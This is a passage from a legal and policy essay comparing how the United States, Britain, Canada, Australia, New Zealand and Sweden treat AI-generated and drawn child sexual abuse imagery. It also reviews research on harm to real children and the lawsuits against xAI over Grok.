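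The appeal did not affect the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The production charge is the most awkward, because Anderegg may have a right to keep pictures that he can be prosecuted for making. In 1971 Justice Hugo Black complained that the Court was narrowing *Stanley* until it protected only a man who wrote, printed and read his salacious books in his own home. Black was joking about an unlikely person, but the description now fits anyone with an image generator on a home computer.

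### The five test cases

The table shows how section 1466A applies to each case, assuming that a jury finds the image obscene.

| Case | Producing, sending or receiving | Keeping at home |
|---|---|---|
| A: recording | Yes | Yes, because *Osborne* overrides the right |
| B: convincing alteration | Yes | Unsettled |
| C: crude alteration | Yes | Unsettled |
| D: photorealistic, no real child | Yes | No in the Seventh Circuit |
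| E: drawing, no real child | Yes | No, on the Seventh Circuit's reasoning |

Unlike the federal definition of abuse imagery, section 1466A treats all five cases alike when someone makes or sends the image. The statute has no realism test, but realism may still affect the verdict. Jurors may find a photorealistic picture more offensive than a drawing of the same scene, and may be more willing to see artistic value in the drawing.

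The law on possession at home is unsettled for Cases B and C because the government conceded that Anderegg's case involved no real children. A court that follows Costa would probably treat an altered image like a recording, while one that follows Duggan would not.

### Offence as a ground for punishment

The best argument for the obscenity route is that it rests on a community's judgement that some material is too degrading to trade in, which no study of offenders can refute. Bans based on grooming, encouragement or the market depend on claims about behaviour that research could disprove. Obscenity law also protects serious work, which the 1996 Act failed to do. A film-maker who portrays abuse to condemn it can rely on the film's value, whereas under a realism test he would have to argue about how convincing the scene looks.

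The obscenity route also helps prosecutors. When someone sends a photorealistic file to another person, prosecutors can charge it as obscene without finding out how the sender made it. For this reason, Anderegg's alleged conduct towards a child can still be punished.

Community standards are a weaker safeguard than they appear. They vary by place, so the same picture could in theory be obscene in one district and lawful in another. In practice, Hall and Carpenter are probably right that nearly all juries will condemn sexual depictions of children. This makes the law more predictable, but the two parts of the test that rely on community standards then exclude very little, and a defendant's best hope is to show that the work has serious value.

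A law based on offence also overlooks the person with the strongest complaint. If a boy alters a classmate's photograph, jurors in an obscenity trial must decide whether the picture offends the community's standards, but prosecutors do not have to prove that it distressed her. The statutory penalty range is also the same for receiving a drawing of an invented child as for receiving a recording of a real one, although only the recording has a victim.

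*Stanley* rules out the moral argument for punishing possession at home. Prosecutors in Anderegg's case therefore had to rely on theories of injury that the Supreme Court had already rejected for images that show no real child. Their concession that his images showed no real child made the case simpler than many later ones will be. If police find photorealistic files on a home computer and nobody can tell whether they are recordings, a court will have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If prosecutors must prove that a child is real, the obscenity charge gives them no advantage over an ordinary charge of possessing abuse imagery. If the defendant must prove that the files are synthetic, his right to keep them will depend on records he may not have.

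## Bans that apply whether or not the image looks real

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand make it a crime to possess some sexual drawings of invented children. These bans have no realism test, and prosecutors do not have to show that the picture hurt anyone. Under the reasoning in Anderegg's case, an American could lawfully keep the same drawings at home.

Some defenders of such bans think a sexual picture of a child is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to. Others think it degrades children as a group, much as racist propaganda degrades people without naming any of them. The Swedish government relied mainly on the second reason when it extended its ban to drawings, according to Sweden's supreme court (Högsta domstolen, 2012). The Swedish prosecution authority's guidance, *Barnpornografibrott* (Åklagarmyndigheten, 2026), still treats the offence as one against the state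 that violates children in general. A man who films himself abusing a child therefore commits two crimes, one against the child and one against children as a group.

The comparison with propaganda fits publishing better than possession, though many of the disputed cases are about possession. Propaganda hurts a group by changing how other people treat its members, so it needs an audience, and a drawing kept private is seen only by its owner.

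### Section 62 in the United Kingdom

Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since April 2010. It makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image", which must meet three conditions:

1. It is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume somebody produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
2. It focuses on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of several listed sexual acts involving a child or in a child's presence.
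3. It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

The child may be imaginary, and counts as a child if the predominant impression is of someone under 18.

Photographs and pseudo-photographs fall outside section 62 because older laws cover them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors in England and Wales to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, or if it is a tracing of a photograph, they should charge it under the older laws. Realism therefore affects the sentence but not whether the image is illegal. The maximum prison term is three years for possessing a prohibited image and five for possessing a pseudo-photograph.

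The third condition is easier to meet than its wording suggests, because the Crown Prosecution Service reads "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of obscenity in the ordinary dictionary sense. British jurors also do not have to consider serious artistic value separately, unlike American jurors applying *Miller*.

The first condition gives artists some protection instead. If a picture belongs to a series, jurors consider it in that context, so an explicit panel in a serious graphic novel may not count as pornographic. Films approved by the official classifiers are exempt, except for scenes extracted for sexual arousal. Books have no such exemption, so a manga collector must rely on the rule about context.

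The accused has a defence if he proves that he had a legitimate reason for possessing the image, or that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. He also has a defence if somebody sent it unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. None of these defences protects a person merely because he drew the image himself. Childlight found that making such an image is not a crime in England and Wales, but the artist can commit one by keeping it. By contrast, prosecutors may charge Anderegg with making his images but not with keeping them at home.

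### *Sharpe* and imaginary children

In *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a "person" in the Criminal Code's definition of child pornography could be imaginary. It said Parliament meant to punish possession of material that poses a reasoned risk of harm to children, and that works of the imagination can pose that risk. A drawing depicts someone under 18 if a reasonable observer would see it that way. The court read the other terms narrowly. For example, "explicit sexual activity" means graphic and unambiguous depictions of nudity or intimate acts, so a picture of teenagers kissing is lawful.

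Canada's highest court justified the country's ban on drawings by predicting harm to real children, without relying on the idea that drawings degrade them. The judges required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", which lets Parliament act before researchers agree. But if studies showed convincingly that drawings neither encourage offenders nor help them groom children, the ban on possessing them would be hard to defend, whereas such findings would not affect a ban based on degradation.

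The judges also read two exceptions into the law, one for works that a person creates alone and keeps private, and one for private recordings of lawful sexual activity. The Criminal Law Notebook notes that the second applies only if everyone shown consented to the recording. It also quotes Justice Tholl of the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal on the first exception, from *R v Fisher* (2022). Tholl accepted that self-made material can still distort its owner's thinking and feed fantasies, but said the Supreme Court had found that its expressive value outweighed these risks. He thought the requirement that the work be self-created and completely private had "weighed heavily" in that decision.

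It is unclear whether a person who uses an image generator has "created" the result, since he chooses the subject but the software supplies the face, the pose and the setting. A court could say that he created the picture because no other person did. It could also say that he did not, because the exception protects people working out their own thoughts and he did not imagine most of what the picture shows. The second reading is closer to the judges' reasons in 2001. Canada's change of terminology in October 2025 did not resolve this question.

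### *McEwen v Simmons*

In February 2008, a Sydney magistrate convicted Alan McEwen over cartoons that showed the children from *The Simpsons* in sexual acts. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases* lists a state charge of possession and a federal charge of using a computer to access the material. The magistrate fined him A$3,000 and imposed a two-year good behaviour bond for each offence, according to the Irish Examiner's *Simpsons-style cartoon is child porn*.

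In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), McEwen argued on appeal that a cartoon character is not a "person". Justice Michael Adams of the New South Wales Supreme Court disagreed. Crikey, an Australian news site, quotes him as holding that a drawing depicts a person if it shows "some semblance of human form". Adams acknowledged the great difference between a cartoon and a photograph, but upheld the convictions.

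NetFamilyNews' *Oz landmark child porn ruling* cites a BBC report that Adams also thought the cartoons could "fuel demand" for material involving real abuse. This market theory fits the facts poorly, because nobody could mistake a *Simpsons* parody for a recording, and a person who downloads the parody is not an obvious customer for recordings of real abuse. The conviction did not depend on the theory, since the dispute was about what "person" meant.

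The term "child abuse material", now used in Australian law, covers fictional characters and drawings of people who appear to be under 18, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Books, Cartoons and Dolls Can Amount to ‘Child Pornography’*. The federal definition also requires that reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances. Australian judges concluded that fictional people are covered largely by reading their own statutes. In a decision published by Queensland Judgments, a court called the Canadian case *Sharpe* "of no real guidance" because the Canadian provision was so different. Neither side before the Australian court disputed that the state's definition covered fictional people.

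### New Zealand's "objectionable" publications

New Zealand's general censorship law of 1993 covers books, films and pictures. Under the wording reproduced in *A Critique of the Possession Offence*, a publication is "objectionable" if it deals with matters such as sex, cruelty or violence in a way that makes its availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". It is automatically objectionable if it promotes or supports the sexual exploitation of children, or tends to do so.

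A work can depict exploitation without promoting it. A graphic novel about a child's abuse, for example, may include a disturbing scene and make readers hate the abuser. The New Zealand test lets censors pass such a book without a special defence for art. But it also creates uncertainty for artists, who can judge whether a character looks under 18 more easily than whether a censor will think the drawing "tends to" support exploitation.

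Because New Zealand's test is broad, legislators have not had to write a new law for AI images. Kepal Richards, a detective who works on online child exploitation, told the NZ Herald that the law puts the country "in a better place" than some of its partners. Prosecutors do not need to identify a victim. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, according to the newspaper.

### Sentences for AI-generated images

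The NZ Herald describes three cases that New Zealand judges decided in late 2024 and early 2025:

- In Wellington, a man told police that a hacker was blackmailing him over six AI-generated, anime-style images on his computer. The judge discharged him without a conviction.
- In Auckland, a 53-year-old man had AI-generated images as well as 650 images of real children, nearly all in the least serious category. He received community detention and intensive supervision.
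- In Christchurch, a 35-year-old man received three and a half years in prison for making, possessing, distributing and exporting abuse imagery. About half of his 1,345 files were computer-generated.

Only the Wellington case seems to have involved just synthetic images, and it ended with no punishment. The other two men also had images that were not computer-generated, and the Christchurch man had distributed material, so their sentences are a poor guide to what a judge would impose for synthetic images alone.

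Some earlier Australian sentences over cartoons were severe. The Register (2010) reported that a Queensland judge gave a man a suspended 12-month prison sentence over images of characters from *The Simpsons*, *The Powerpuff Girls* and *The Incredibles*, and put him on the sex offenders register. The judge said the sentence was severe because it was the man's second offence.

### What else these bans catch

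Critics object that legislators have confused a picture of a crime with the crime itself. Gotell (2001), in *Inverting Image and Reality*, wrote that in the anxious atmosphere around *Sharpe*, fantasy and representation had become "equated with reality", and described the reaction as a moral panic. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013) made a more practical complaint about section 62, arguing that the offence was already broad and needed limiting, at a time when there was a proposal to widen it.

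Some of these bans can criminalise young people for their own private drawings. Suppose a 16-year-old draws explicit pictures of characters her own age and shows nobody. In Canada, the first *Sharpe* exception protects her. Sweden has a similar exemption for hand-made drawings that the artist does not intend to share. Section 62 has no such exception, so in England she commits an offence if the drawings are pornographic and obscene. Some countries' bans also cover writing. The Canadian definition in *Sharpe* covered texts that advocate sexual crimes against children, and New Zealand's covers any publication that tends to support exploitation.

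When a crime has no injured victim, judges also lack the usual measure of its seriousness. They can count the files, grade how offensive the pictures are or look at the offender's record, as the Queensland judge did. These may be reasonable guides to how dangerous someone is, but using them can lead to very different sentences for two people who have done no measurable harm.

### The Swedish manga case

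Simon Lundström, a Swedish manga translator, had 51 drawings on his computer that prosecutors considered criminal. A district court convicted him in 2010 and fined him 25,000 kronor. An appeal court found 39 of the drawings criminal and reduced the fine to 5,600 kronor, about US$800, according to Loo's *Swedish Manga Translator's Child Porn Charges Overturned* (2012).

On 15 June 2012, Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted him. The judges agreed that the drawings were pornographic and portrayed children, and that legislators had meant the ban to include even unrealistic drawings. But 38 of the 39 drawings showed obvious fantasy figures, and the judges thought the reasons for the ban were much weaker for those. That made it unclear whether the offence covered them, so the judges turned to the Swedish constitution, which allows limits on free expression and access to information only as far as necessary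 to achieve their purpose.

The judges considered each of the legislators' reasons. The drawings clearly did not record any abuse. The risk that somebody might use them to lure a child did not justify such a far-reaching limit, and neither did the insult to children in general, which the judges considered much smaller than with realistic pictures. They also gave weight to manga's place in Japanese culture, although they doubted that most of the drawings were clearly art. They concluded that punishing possession of the 38 drawings would go further than necessary, and read the offence as not covering them.

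The last drawing looked realistic, so the ban applied to it. The judges excused Lundström because he was an expert on Japanese culture who had lived in Japan and kept many manga drawings, of which only this one was criminal. Someone with no professional interest in manga might well have been convicted for having the same drawing.

In effect, the judges turned a depiction ban into a realism test, at least for possession. They did not reject the theory that pornographic pictures degrade children as a group, but they treated the extent of the degradation as depending largely on realism. That is open to question, because if the degradation lies in presenting children as sexual objects, a cartoon can do that effectively too. But a judge who weighs the degradation against free expression has to decide how serious it is, and it is reasonable to think that a picture degrades real children less when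 it barely resembles them.

Lundström told the Swedish news agency TT that he was relieved for Sweden as well as for himself, according to The Local. Maria Abrahamsson, a member of parliament, was less satisfied. In her 2012 motion *Skilj på mangabarn och barn av kött och blod* ("Distinguish between manga children and children of flesh and blood"), she proposed clarifying that "child" in the criminal code means a real child. That would have protected the 39th drawing too, but it would also have made photorealistic images of invented children lawful, which few people had reason to worry about in 2012.

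The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) now relies on the ruling in its guidance on AI images, citing it for the rule that handling such material can be criminal if it is realistic enough. The authority also says there are strong reasons to question the common view that only pictures of real abuse can amount to the aggravated offence. In spring 2026, Sweden had no leading judgment on AI images.

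### Defences, discretion and lower penalties

Supporters of depiction bans reply that defences protect serious work. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Canada read the defence of "artistic merit" broadly, to cover any expression that people may reasonably view as art. The accused had only to point to facts that supported the defence, and the Crown then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But in 2005 Parliament replaced it with a narrower defence that requires a legitimate purpose, such as art, and no undue risk of harm to people under 18. Australian law has exceptions for artistic, journalistic and medical purposes. These defences help a novelist more than a teenager with a sketchbook, because she may not think of her drawings as art.

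In Britain, a child whose drawing of an imaginary person falls under section 62 is protected mainly by prosecutors' judgement. A charge needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, but according to the Crown Prosecution Service, any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent, and the decision to charge counts as giving it. The requirement does keep the decision away from the police and private individuals. The guidance also says that prosecuting a child who makes an indecent image of herself is highly unlikely to be in the public interest. It doesn't mention a child who draws somebody imaginary, so although she would probably not be prosecuted, she could not know that in advance.

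Lower penalties partly address the complaint that the ban is disproportionate. Parliament set a maximum of three years for prohibited images, accepting that an obscene drawing is less serious than an image that passes for a photograph. An adult convicted under section 62 joins the sex offenders register only if sentenced to two years or more. But any conviction automatically bars the offender from working with children, so a teacher could lose their career over a single drawing.

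If somebody shares a sexual deepfake of a recognisable real child, Swedish prosecutors can charge defamation as well as the depiction offence, because the two offences protect different interests. The judge can then punish the harm to that child as well as the offence against children in general.

### The five test cases

The table covers possession. Its UK column combines section 62 with the laws on photographs. Its entries apply only to images that meet the other conditions of the offence, such as obscenity in Britain or promotion of exploitation in New Zealand.

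| Case | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand | Sweden after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: convincing alteration | Yes | Yes, private exception doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: crude alteration | Yes | Yes, private exception doubtful | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| D: photorealistic, no real child | Yes | Yes, private exception arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
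| E: drawing, no real child | Yes, lower penalty | Yes, unless self-made and private | Yes | Yes | No |

A depiction ban does better than a realism test in Case C. It protects the child in a crude alteration without a special rule about recognisable people, and a defendant gains nothing by arguing that the picture would fool nobody. The child's position is less certain in Sweden. The 2012 judges were considering fantasy figures, and a court might reasonably hold that a picture of a real child is not a fantasy figure, however badly made.

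A ban that gives that protection also covers case E, in which the only possible injury is to children in general or to public morals. A legislature could protect the child in case C and restrict less expression if it banned sexual images of recognisable children but left obvious fantasy alone.

### The same image in London and Wisconsin

Suppose a man in London and a man in Wisconsin each keep the same photorealistic image on a home computer. It shows no real child, and neither man has shared it. The Londoner commits a crime by possessing a pseudo-photograph, and a more serious one if he made it. He could also be charged separately over the tool he used. If the image were an obscene drawing, section 62 would apply instead. In Wisconsin, the federal appeals court's reading of *Stanley* protects the man who keeps either image at home. If both men emailed their copies to a friend, both could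 face prosecution.

Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, attributes the difference to constitutional law, since the American ruling has no real counterpart in Britain. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot strike it down. The Convention also allows proportionate limits on privacy and expression to protect morals or other people's rights.

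Canadian judges can strike down laws, but they upheld most of the possession ban in *Sharpe* because they required less proof of harm than American judges do. The power to strike down laws is therefore only part of the explanation. Evidence that synthetic images lead some viewers to abuse children would directly strengthen the case for the Canadian ban, while an American court would still ask whether the connection was direct enough to justify a ban.

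## Does synthetic imagery lead to the abuse of real children?

There is little direct evidence that synthetic images either lead to or prevent the abuse of real children. Researchers and courts have considered four possible links: what viewers go on to do, the trade in recordings of real abuse, grooming and blackmail, and the demand for recordings to train image generators. Nearly all the research on viewers is about recordings, but legislators and judges have applied it to synthetic images. The evidence on blackmail and training data is mostly about synthetic images.

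### Viewing and contact offending

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, reported in 2021 that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. The judges in Anderegg's case quoted this figure in a footnote of their opinion, reproduced by LAW.co. "Aggravating conduct" is the Commission's own category, and the judges did not say how much of it was contact abuse.

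Even if all of it were contact abuse, the figure would not show that viewing leads to abuse. It describes people the police caught, and the police are more likely to catch a viewer who has also abused a child, because the child may tell somebody. Suppose 10,000 people view abuse imagery and 500 of them, or 5 percent, also abuse children. If the police catch half of those 500 but only one in 30 of the other 9,500, and courts convict everyone caught, 250 abusers and about 317 other viewers will be convicted. Abusers then make up 44 percent of those convicted, almost nine times their share of all viewers.

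The 43.9 percent would also include a man who abused a child in 2010 and downloaded images in 2018, although those images cannot have caused the earlier abuse. There is also no comparison group. To show an effect, researchers would need to know what share of similar people who never viewed the material have abused a child.

The judges also quoted a 2009 paper on sexual fantasies by Kevin Williams and colleagues, which gives three explanations for a link between fantasy and behaviour. Fantasies may encourage people to act, people may use fantasies to relive earlier acts, or something else, such as a high sex drive, may cause both. The same explanations could apply to images. Sexual interest in children is an obvious possible common cause, since it could lead a person both to view images and to abuse a child.

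But sexual interest alone cannot explain contact abuse. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offender Behavior*, a chapter of its 2012 report, describes research in which people convicted over abuse imagery were much more likely to be sexually aroused by children than people who had committed contact offences. If arousal alone drove contact abuse, one would expect the reverse. The psychologist Michael Seto's model of sexual offending allows for other causes by separating motives from facilitators, such as alcohol or poor self-control, and from circumstances, such as being alone with a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues use the model to argue that synthetic images can be both a facilitator and a circumstance. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the model does not measure how much the images contribute to abuse.

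In its 2012 report, the Commission concluded that most research did not find that viewing causes sex offences in people with no other risk factors. It also cited research on offenders assessed as low-risk, in which the frequency of pornography use did not appear to predict reoffending. Because both findings concern people who were unlikely to offend anyway, they do not show whether images make a difference to the people legislators worry about most, those who already have a strong sexual interest in children and regular access to a child.

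Follow-up studies report much lower rates than 43.9 percent. According to ZMO Law's *The Sentencing Commission Reports on Federal Child Pornography Offenses*, a law firm's summary of the 2012 report, 3.6 percent of the offenders followed for eight and a half years committed a contact sex offence in that time, and 70 percent committed no new offence of any kind. *United States Sentencing Commission* (2021), a page by the advocacy group Florida Action Committee, cites a 4.3 percent reoffending rate over three years for people released in 2015. That rate presumably counts only new sex offences, since about 30 percent of the earlier group committed some new offence.

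These low figures, which opponents of long sentences cite, are no better than the 43.9 percent figure as evidence about whether the imagery causes abuse. They miss unreported abuse. They also describe people who have been arrested, punished and often treated, and who may behave differently from viewers the police have never found.

Surveys can reach some of those viewers. Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues of people who use abuse imagery. Respondents who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought direct contact with children, particularly online. Many feared that their viewing would escalate into abuse. This is the most worrying evidence on the subject because it does not depend on who was caught. But a stronger sexual interest in children could explain both the heavier viewing and the attempts at contact,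 and respondents' fears do not show that they went on to commit abuse.

### Two official readings of the research

The national governments in the Council of the European Union have been more confident of a link than the American judges. They claimed that viewing abuse material is "often the first step" towards hands-on abuse, but cited no study.

To say that synthetic imagery leads to abuse can mean either that many abusers viewed images first or that many viewers go on to become abusers. The first claim can be true without the second, just as most heroin users drank alcohol first but few drinkers ever use heroin. A ban on possession needs evidence for the second claim, because it punishes every viewer for a risk that may come from only a few of them.

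The Seventh Circuit judges called the research "inconclusive", which is closer to the evidence. Their reading was "nonexhaustive", as they acknowledged, and the works they quoted date from 2009 to 2021, before image generators were widely available. Their finding therefore applies to recordings and older pornography. Research on photorealistic synthetic images is closer to non-existent than inconclusive. The lack of research does not mean the images are safe, and a ban could still meet Canada's lower standard of proof.

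### From recordings to synthetic images

Synthetic images may affect viewers more than recordings do. A person can have an image made to match his fantasies, including scenes more violent than any recording he could find. He may also think the images are harmless or legal. In a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 40 percent of UK adults either believed AI-generated abuse imagery was legal or were unsure. Ó Ciardha and colleagues worry that such beliefs could draw in people whom fear of the law or conscience would otherwise deter. They also cite the IWF, which found forum users discussing synthetic images as a deliberate "gateway" to recordings.

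Other reasons suggest a lower risk. Somebody who looks for recordings usually has to deal with other offenders, who may encourage him and tell him that abuse is normal. A man who generates images alone at home can avoid them, though he might not. In 2023 the IWF found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month. He may also tell himself that no child was hurt, and it is hard to know whether that belief would lead him to take abuse less seriously or reflects an intention not to hurt a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending.

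Research on recordings of real abuse is a poor guide even to whether synthetic imagery has a larger or smaller effect. A legislator who applies that research to synthetic imagery has to assume that viewers respond to what an image shows, regardless of how it was made.

### Whether synthetic images could replace recordings

People who discuss substitution often combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that synthetic images could replace recordings of real abuse, so fewer people would seek new ones. The other is that synthetic images could replace abuse itself, by giving people with a sexual interest in children an outlet that hurts nobody.

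In 2018, before modern image generators existed, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri suggested that sexual material made without a child may not be harmful in itself, and that access to it might prevent some people from offending. Some population studies seem to support the idea that access prevents offending. Diamond and colleagues (2011), for example, linked greater access to pornography, including abuse imagery, with lower rates of sexual offending. Such studies compare crime rates as access changes, but policing, prosperity and people's willingness to report abuse can change at the same time. They also cover ordinary pornography and recordings, so they provide no direct evidence about the effects of image generators.

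Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison with harm reduction for drug users because a clinic can measure the dose and watch the patient, whereas nobody limits or supervises a man generating images on his own computer. This is a good argument against leaving such images freely available, but it does not rule out a supervised programme. The researchers accept that carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated abuse imagery, might help some people avoid offending.

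They also say that "extraordinary evidence" is needed to claim the images are harmless. That is a fair requirement for anyone who wants to supply the images as therapy, but less fair for someone who objects to a prison sentence. The state also has to justify punishment, and the evidence that the images cause abuse is not much better than the evidence that they are harmless.

Writing for the US Supreme Court in 2002, Justice Kennedy relied on the claim that indistinguishable fakes would drive recordings of real abuse from the market. If that is correct, banning synthetic images would protect the market for recordings by removing their cheapest competitor. But if buyers want real abuse, synthetic images give producers no reason to stop, and Kennedy's main answer to the government's market argument fails.

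The prediction also depends on producers running less risk of prison if they switch to computer-made images. In Britain both kinds of image are illegal, so the incentive to switch is weaker. It is weaker still for a man who abuses a child for his own gratification and films it for status or exchange, because he is not running a business that cheaper images could undercut.

Evidence about the trade gives Kennedy's argument only limited support. The IWF has documented people selling synthetic images and taking custom orders, so some buyers will pay for pictures that cost almost nothing to make. Other evidence suggests that synthetic images can serve as currency. In a class action against xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, lawyers for several young women and girls say that men who altered pictures of their clients traded the results online, according to NPR's *Class action suit against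 AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. If a trader can exchange a synthetic image for a recording, the two are complements, and cheaper synthetic images could increase demand for recordings.

Nobody has good enough figures to say which effect is larger. Bechrakis, in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm*, says that reports of AI-generated images sexualising children rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025. That rise is compatible with either view, because the test is whether the number of new recordings of real abuse has fallen. Reports are a poor measure of that number because they increase when companies search harder or when people share an old file again, and many contain too little information to act on. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, writes that, according to lawyers for Oregon, xAI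 has submitted more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, and investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them.

### Grooming and extortion

Offenders certainly use sexual images to groom children. The Seventh Circuit cited three appeals court decisions for this, but they date from 2001 to 2011, so they provide little evidence about generated images.

Anderegg's own case is a better example, if the government's allegations are true. Prosecutors say he told the child who received his images how he had made them. That fits poorly with the Senate committee's account of grooming, in which the child must believe that other children willingly took part. If such images do help a groomer, they probably work by making the subject familiar.

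There is firmer evidence that offenders use synthetic imagery to extort children. Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American reports of abuse imagery, studied reports of financial sexual extortion in 2024. Among the reports with enough detail to identify the offender's tactics, 11 percent involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. Because the figure covers only those reports, it does not show how many children have received such threats.

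An extortionist who can fabricate a sexual picture of a child no longer has to persuade the child to send one. He needs only an ordinary photograph, and sometimes he only has to threaten to make the fake. He may demand money, personal information or real sexual images. If he demands real images and the child complies, the synthetic image has led directly to a new recording of a real child. This link doesn't depend on any theory about how images affect viewers. Researchers studying sexual extortion in general have found shame, anxiety and suicidal thoughts among its victims, and have linked it to a number of suicides. Convincing fakes probably cause children similar distress.

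Surveys on young people's own use of AI image tools do not show how often the pictures lead to grooming or physical abuse, though they are often cited as evidence that synthetic imagery leads to abuse. In a survey Thorn published in 2024, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. In another survey that year, 56 percent of law enforcement professionals had encountered cases of "nudify" tools used on minors. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying among the motives. Such pictures still injure the children in them.

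The evidence on extortion is a strong reason to ban altered images of real children and to punish threats to make them. It gives little support to a ban on case D, where the image shows no real child who could be threatened.

### Abuse recordings in training data

A generator learns from existing images, so a picture that shows no existing child may still be partly derived from a recording of a real one. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to abuse imagery in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned images. *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, or roughly one image in 1.7 million, though such a search probably misses some. The dataset's maintainers later released a cleaned version, but developers had already trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, the model Anderegg allegedly used, on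 data that included some of the illegal material.

Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who has herself been a target of sexual deepfakes, argues that this undermines the 2002 ruling because actual children were "necessarily" used to make every AI-generated abuse image. Her argument fits some models well, but "necessarily" goes too far. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model may be able to produce such images even if its training data contained no recordings of abuse. They are right that removing recordings from training data is important, but a court could not infer from an image alone that a recording helped to produce it.

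Even where the training data included recordings of abuse, whether their use injures the victims is a separate question from whether it creates demand for such recordings. A survivor may reasonably feel that a company has used her abuse again by training a model on it, whatever the model produces. The market argument, however, depends on demand. The people who compiled LAION-5B collected links from the web automatically, and there is no sign that they wanted the recordings or that anyone made new ones to supply them. Demand is more plausible when offenders adapt a model themselves. The IWF has reported synthetic images of known victims of past abuse, and someone who wants a model to produce such images has a use for recordings of those victims.

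It is less clear that he has a use for new recordings. Many already circulate, and a model can also learn from synthetic images, which would reduce the need for new recordings. The Seventh Circuit judges who raised the demand argument in their concurrence wrote only that the market for synthetic images "may impact" demand for recordings, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### The survivor's suit against xAI

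On 26 August 2026, the day after the *Anderegg* ruling, an abuse survivor sued xAI in a federal court in San Jose. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse and then on Grok's own output, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). The case is a proposed class action, and no court has yet decided whether her claims are true.

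The woman, whom the complaint calls Jane Doe 1, was preschool age when the abuse began. Recordings of it have circulated since at least the early 2000s, and the FBI still notifies her when they surface. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified AI-generated images of her, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She is suing under a law that lets victims recover at least $150,000 per violation, the amount each girl received in the case against Dean Boland. She also wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds.

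Her claim about training seems to rest largely on inference. Grok's terms treat public posts on X as training data by default, so her lawyers argue that abuse imagery posted there probably reached the model. Two of their other allegations have another possible explanation. A user could have produced an image of her by giving Grok an existing picture to alter. The lawyers also say that the "hash values" of known files have turned up in Grok's deepfakes, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. A hash is a digital fingerprint that identifies copies of a file, and some kinds also match slightly edited copies. A match would therefore be good evidence that somebody copied or altered a recording, but weaker evidence that Grok had learned from it. xAI's training records would settle the question, if the court orders the company to produce them.

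xAI did not reply to CyberScoop, and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to AFP. Elon Musk had written in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. In November, answering separate lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia, the company said that users had deliberately broken its rules and worked around its safeguards. It told Silverman that it had since tightened those safeguards, and that it screens both requests and finished images. That reply concerned what users do with Grok and did not deal with the claim about training data.

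Musk's statement is hard to reconcile with an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, though he referred to "naked" images and the estimate covers "sexualised" ones, a broader category. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from late December. It estimated that about 23,000 of the 4.6 million were sexualised images that appeared to show children. That implies about 100 such images in the sample, which is enough to show a substantial problem but not to give an exact total. The estimate also does not show how many of the children were real.

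Other plaintiffs have made similar claims about training. The class action that NPR described covers people whose real childhood pictures were altered with Grok, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026). It now also names Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, and alleges that the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse imagery. In a separate suit over deepfakes, the plaintiff's lawyers say that xAI does not filter sexual and abuse content out of its training data, and that Grok could not produce the deepfakes if xAI did (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*).

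Jane Doe is recognisable in the image of her, so she could show that it is harmful without proving anything about training. The training claim matters more for images that resemble nobody. Proof that a company had trained its model on recordings would help prosecutors argue that real children were used to make those images too.

### The study that would settle it

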